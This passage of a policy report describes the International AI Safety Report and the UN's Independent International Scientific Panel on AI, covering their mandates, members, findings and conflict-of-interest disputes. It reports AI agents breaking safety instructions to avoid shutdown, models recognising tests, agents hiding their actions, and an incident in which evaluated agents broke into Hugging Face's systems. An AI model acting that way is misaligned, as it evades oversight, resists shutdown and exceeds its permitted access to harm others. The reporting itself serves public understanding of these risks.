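The reliance on preprints and company documents is a harder problem. For example, the success rates for prompt injection in the second Key Update come from the developers, who have an interest in looking careful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that companies have incentives to withhold important information, and that the evidence for some risks consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Waiting for peer review would have been worse, because the report would then have contained almost nothing about the newest models. The evidence has also improved. According to Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, Clare said at a seminar in Washington in February 2026 that the team now had far more empirical evidence and concrete cases to draw on than in 2023.

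### How quickly the findings aged

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days to solve. The best models answered about 10% of them correctly at the start of 2025, when the first edition was published, and about 25% that October, Bengio and colleagues reported when they launched the first Key Update.

AI also improved quickly at programming. The second edition projected that AI would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the pace of early 2026 held. By December 2026, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

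A score in a yearly report is therefore likely to mislead anyone who reads it six months later. The findings about why AI is hard to test and why developers share little information should stay accurate longer, so policymakers would do better to rely on those.

### Current status

No third edition, further Key Update or permanent home for the report appears to have been announced by early December 2026. When the second edition came out, the Secretariat was still in the UK's AI Security Institute, a year after the UK had promised to host it until the countries found another host. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025), a web page last revised in June 2026, still lists only two updates. If the team keeps publishing yearly, the next full edition would be due in early 2027. The UK's published commitment to Bengio as Chair covered only 2025. He stayed on for the second edition,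 but the rules do not specify who would appoint a successor.

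## The United Nations panel and its relation to the report, 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report still has no permanent home, but the UN has set up a standing scientific body on the same subject, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Bengio co-chairs the panel.

### How the UN Panel came about

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI policy. The Advisory Body was a temporary expert group that the International AI Safety Report was meant to inform under its original terms. UN member states took up both proposals the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the two bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025,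 in resolution 79/325. The UN Panel must write a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which it presents to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments that companies, researchers and civil society groups also attend, and it has no power to regulate.

Analysts had already proposed ways for a UN panel to work alongside the existing report. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, wanted a slow, broad UN assessment with heavy government involvement and a separate fast, narrow assessment by independent scientists. The UN Panel has the breadth they proposed, but it publishes every year and governments take no part in the writing. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that working groups publish findings twice a year, and that an expert committee turn these findings into an annual report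 in time for the Dialogue. An advisory council would then review the report. The UN adopted the annual report, the timing and the option of working groups, but left out the council.

Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the UN Panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Both sides agreed more easily that it needed protection from large technology companies and from UN agencies competing for money and mandates.

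Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not set out how the UN Panel would get its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, member governments write those rules in plenary, but Oweke notes that the UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to devise them without guidance from governments.

### The members and the vote

The UN invited applications to the panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, proposed 40 of them. He had to weigh expertise, discipline, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to nominations from governments. Members serve three-year terms, and no country may have more than two members.

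The resolution had passed by consensus, but the General Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The second edition of the report came out that month without American support. According to Euronews (2026), Guterres said the UN Panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity.

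The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, could join despite their government's vote because members serve in a personal capacity. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

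### How the two bodies compare

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founding authority | The UK government, with the support of the countries at Bletchley | The UN General Assembly |
| Mandate | Summarise research without recommending policy | Summarise research every year without prescribing policy |
| Scope | Capabilities, risks and safeguards; since 2026 mainly emerging risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts; only non-military AI |
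| Selection | The UK chose the Chair, who chooses the writers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them; they elect their co-chairs |
| Control of the text | The Chair, after comments from governments' nominees | The members, by broad consensus |
| Secretariat | The UK's AI Security Institute | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates it, with staff from other UN bodies |
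| Funding | The UK government | Donors; for the preliminary report Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

The UN Panel's legal basis is much closer to the IPCC's than the report's is, and no single government can dissolve the panel. But governments have less contact with its text than with the report's. Their nominees to the report's Expert Advisory Panel see drafts and may record a dissent, whereas nobody comments on the UN Panel's drafts on a government's behalf. The UN Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the FAQ. So neither body has anything like the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Governments can still influence what the UN Panel studies, because it has offered to take on new tasks that they set.

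Bengio defended this arrangement when the UN Panel published its first findings. According to the UN transcript of the briefing, a reporter for the news agency AFP pointed out that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, citing the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. He said people who had seen that process had advised the UN Panel to keep science and policy apart, and that the Global Dialogue would handle policy. This separation protects the findings from bargaining, but it leaves the UN Panel with the same weakness as the report, because no government has agreed to the findings. Governments can discuss them at the Dialogue, a forum the report never had, but do not have to accept any of them.

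The two bodies also treat companies differently. Bengio lets AI companies comment on drafts of the report, but his writers may ignore the comments. By Oweke's count, four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and as members they help decide what the panel's text says.

The resolution limits the UN Panel to non-military AI, which rules out more than autonomous weapons. The panel concluded that its mandate also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. The report therefore remains the more useful source for governments worried about AI and biological weapons.

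Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to have the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the UN Panel's Secretariat and preferred to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI. That office, under Amandeep Gill, coordinates the Secretariat anyway, with members from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The staff who help with drafting answer to the UN Panel's members on content, to protect the Panel's independence.

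### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said at the briefing that the writing took about a month and a half. That was very fast even for an AI assessment, and the members postponed wider consultation with outside experts.

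Many of the panel's findings on capabilities and control resemble those in the report's second edition. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. There was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and in laboratory settings some had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models may also recognise when they are being tested.

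The larger differences are in the subjects that the report leaves out or dropped in 2026:

- **Concentration.** The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025.
- **Inequality.** There are more than 7,000 spoken languages, but developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. The UN's trade and development body counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that took no part in major discussions of AI governance.
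- **Benefits.** AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness because a care network already existed to treat them.
- **Work.** In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The UN Panel took this as evidence that institutions shape the outcome, though differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

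Bengio's team had justified narrowing the report partly by saying that the UN Panel and others would assess AI's broader effects. The UN Panel has now begun to do this, but its treatment is still thin. Its preliminary report has fewer than 60 pages, including nine of references, and lists AI's environmental effects among the subjects on which evidence is lacking.

Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the same process, pointing out that the UN Panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The members wrote instead that they broadly agreed and that nobody had to endorse every point, so readers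 of the preliminary report cannot tell which findings the 40 members argued over. Tucker and colleagues wanted the report to include competing views, with standard wording for how confident the experts were in each. Bengio's report handles disagreement better, since its writers set out how far experts disagree about the pace of progress and about loss of control.

Tucker and colleagues also asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got so much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the UN Panel's most prominent members. The complaint seems exaggerated, because much of the preliminary report is about inequality, human rights and children. But the members did not explain how they ranked their subjects, so outsiders cannot easily check the complaint.

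In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the UN Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who develop and train them. He fears that policies based on this definition will make it harder to hold those people accountable. However, his article quotes a passage in which the UN Panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and elsewhere the Panel's members describe how many such decisions private firms make. This weakens his objection, although legislators may well copy the definition without reading the rest.

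The ban on prescribing policy was also hard to follow strictly. At the briefing, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the UN Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Both co-chairs declined to answer because of the panel's mandate, and Ressa said that neutrality made the work "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". But she also came close to making a recommendation when she told reporters that the most urgent shift in governance was from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it.

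### Shared people and overlapping work

At least four members of the UN Panel besides Bengio have worked on the report: Balaraman Ravindran of India, Hoda Heidari of Iran, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil. Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's Secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the report's Expert Advisory Panel.

The two reports also share ideas. The executive summary of the preliminary report uses the term "evidence dilemma", which Bengio's International AI Safety Report had popularised, without mentioning its source. Bengio did not mention the source either when he told reporters that governments faced "what has been called an evidence dilemma". The preliminary report's 386 references do include the 2026 edition of his report twice, for example on how much the safety of AI depends on developers' goodwill, and the first Key Update once.

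Agreement between the UN panel and the report is weaker confirmation than it may look, because they rely on much of the same research and one scientist leads the report and helps lead the panel.

The UN presents its panel as something new. Guterres called it the "first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN Panel's FAQ contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". Bengio and colleagues presented their second edition as a complement to the UN's work. The UN's claim is fair if "global" means that every member state had a say in creating the body, since only about 30 countries nominate anyone to the report's panel. It is less fair as a description of the work, since Bengio's team was not producing a one-off report. By the time the UN Panel first met, they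 had produced an interim edition, two full editions and two Key Updates.

*AI Will Affect Everyone’s Future. Its Governance Can’t Belong to a Few*, an opinion article published by Tech Policy Press on the day of the launch, described the UK-funded report and similar projects as "largely moving in isolation" and urged governments to use the Global Dialogue to connect them. The obvious way to divide the work would be for Bengio's report to focus on the dangers of frontier AI and for the UN Panel to cover everything else.

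But the UN Panel did not keep to such a division. In July it had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as possible subjects for its thematic briefs, the short papers it may publish between annual reports. The first brief, on 21 September 2026, was about loss of control, which is central to Bengio's report. It dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions for losing control: an AI system has a goal that people did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. He said that all three had occurred together in a real system.

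The members' immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and that safeguards were improving more slowly than AI's capabilities. They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

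The subject was a sensible choice, since governments needed an explanation quickly and world leaders were gathering in New York that week. Bengio's team created the Key Updates for this kind of event but has not issued one since November 2025. If the UN Panel keeps responding to events in frontier AI, governments will have less reason to pay for two assessments.

### The dispute over conflicts of interest

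Before the General Assembly chose the UN Panel's members, the United Nations University (2025) advised such scientific panels to draw on the private sector's knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. That is difficult in AI because companies employ or fund many of the leading researchers. The Panel requires its members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

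In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues objected that the public could not see UN Panel members' declarations of interest. The Panel had named its donors but had not disclosed how much each had given or on what conditions. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture, and acknowledged that practice varies. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They wanted the UN Panel to publish its members' declarations, set up such a committee with rules for when members must step aside, and pool donations so that no government's money pays for a particular output. One of the five critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the UN Panel.

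On 25 September, the British news site Byline Times alleged that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems the panel assesses (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is damaging for a body whose main asset is its independence, but it does not show that anyone changed a finding to please a donor. The panel's brief on the OpenAI incident, published four days earlier, was critical of OpenAI. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to publish the declarations, which the UN Panel could do without asking governments.

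*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that each of Bengio's roles may have its own safeguards but that nobody visibly checks how they fit together. It describes a £720,000 contract that the British government planned in April 2025 to award without competition to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The first reason the government gave was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". According to Kahl, Bengio also joined the advisory board of a research programme that funds a project he leads at LawZero, where he is co-president. Kahl does not argue that any one of these roles is improper. Bengio's co-chairmanship of the UN panel adds another role and strengthens the case for an outside check.

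### The first Global Dialogue and the plans for 2027

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and participants discussed the preliminary report in four thematic groups. eTrade for all, a UN-linked partnership on digital trade, reported that Guterres drew three main points from the preliminary report: the speed of AI development, the concentration of power, and how persuasive AI-generated falsehoods can be. Bengio said that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly in June, governments asked mostly about the divide between countries with advanced AI and those that depend on them. Their interest in this divide helps explain why many governments wanted a UN body with a wider remit than that of the International AI Safety Report.

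The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced at the July launch that it will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Governments will also review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins that autumn. If Bengio's team publishes a third edition of the International AI Safety Report early in 2027, as its past schedule suggests, governments will receive two assessments of AI within a few months, both led by Bengio.
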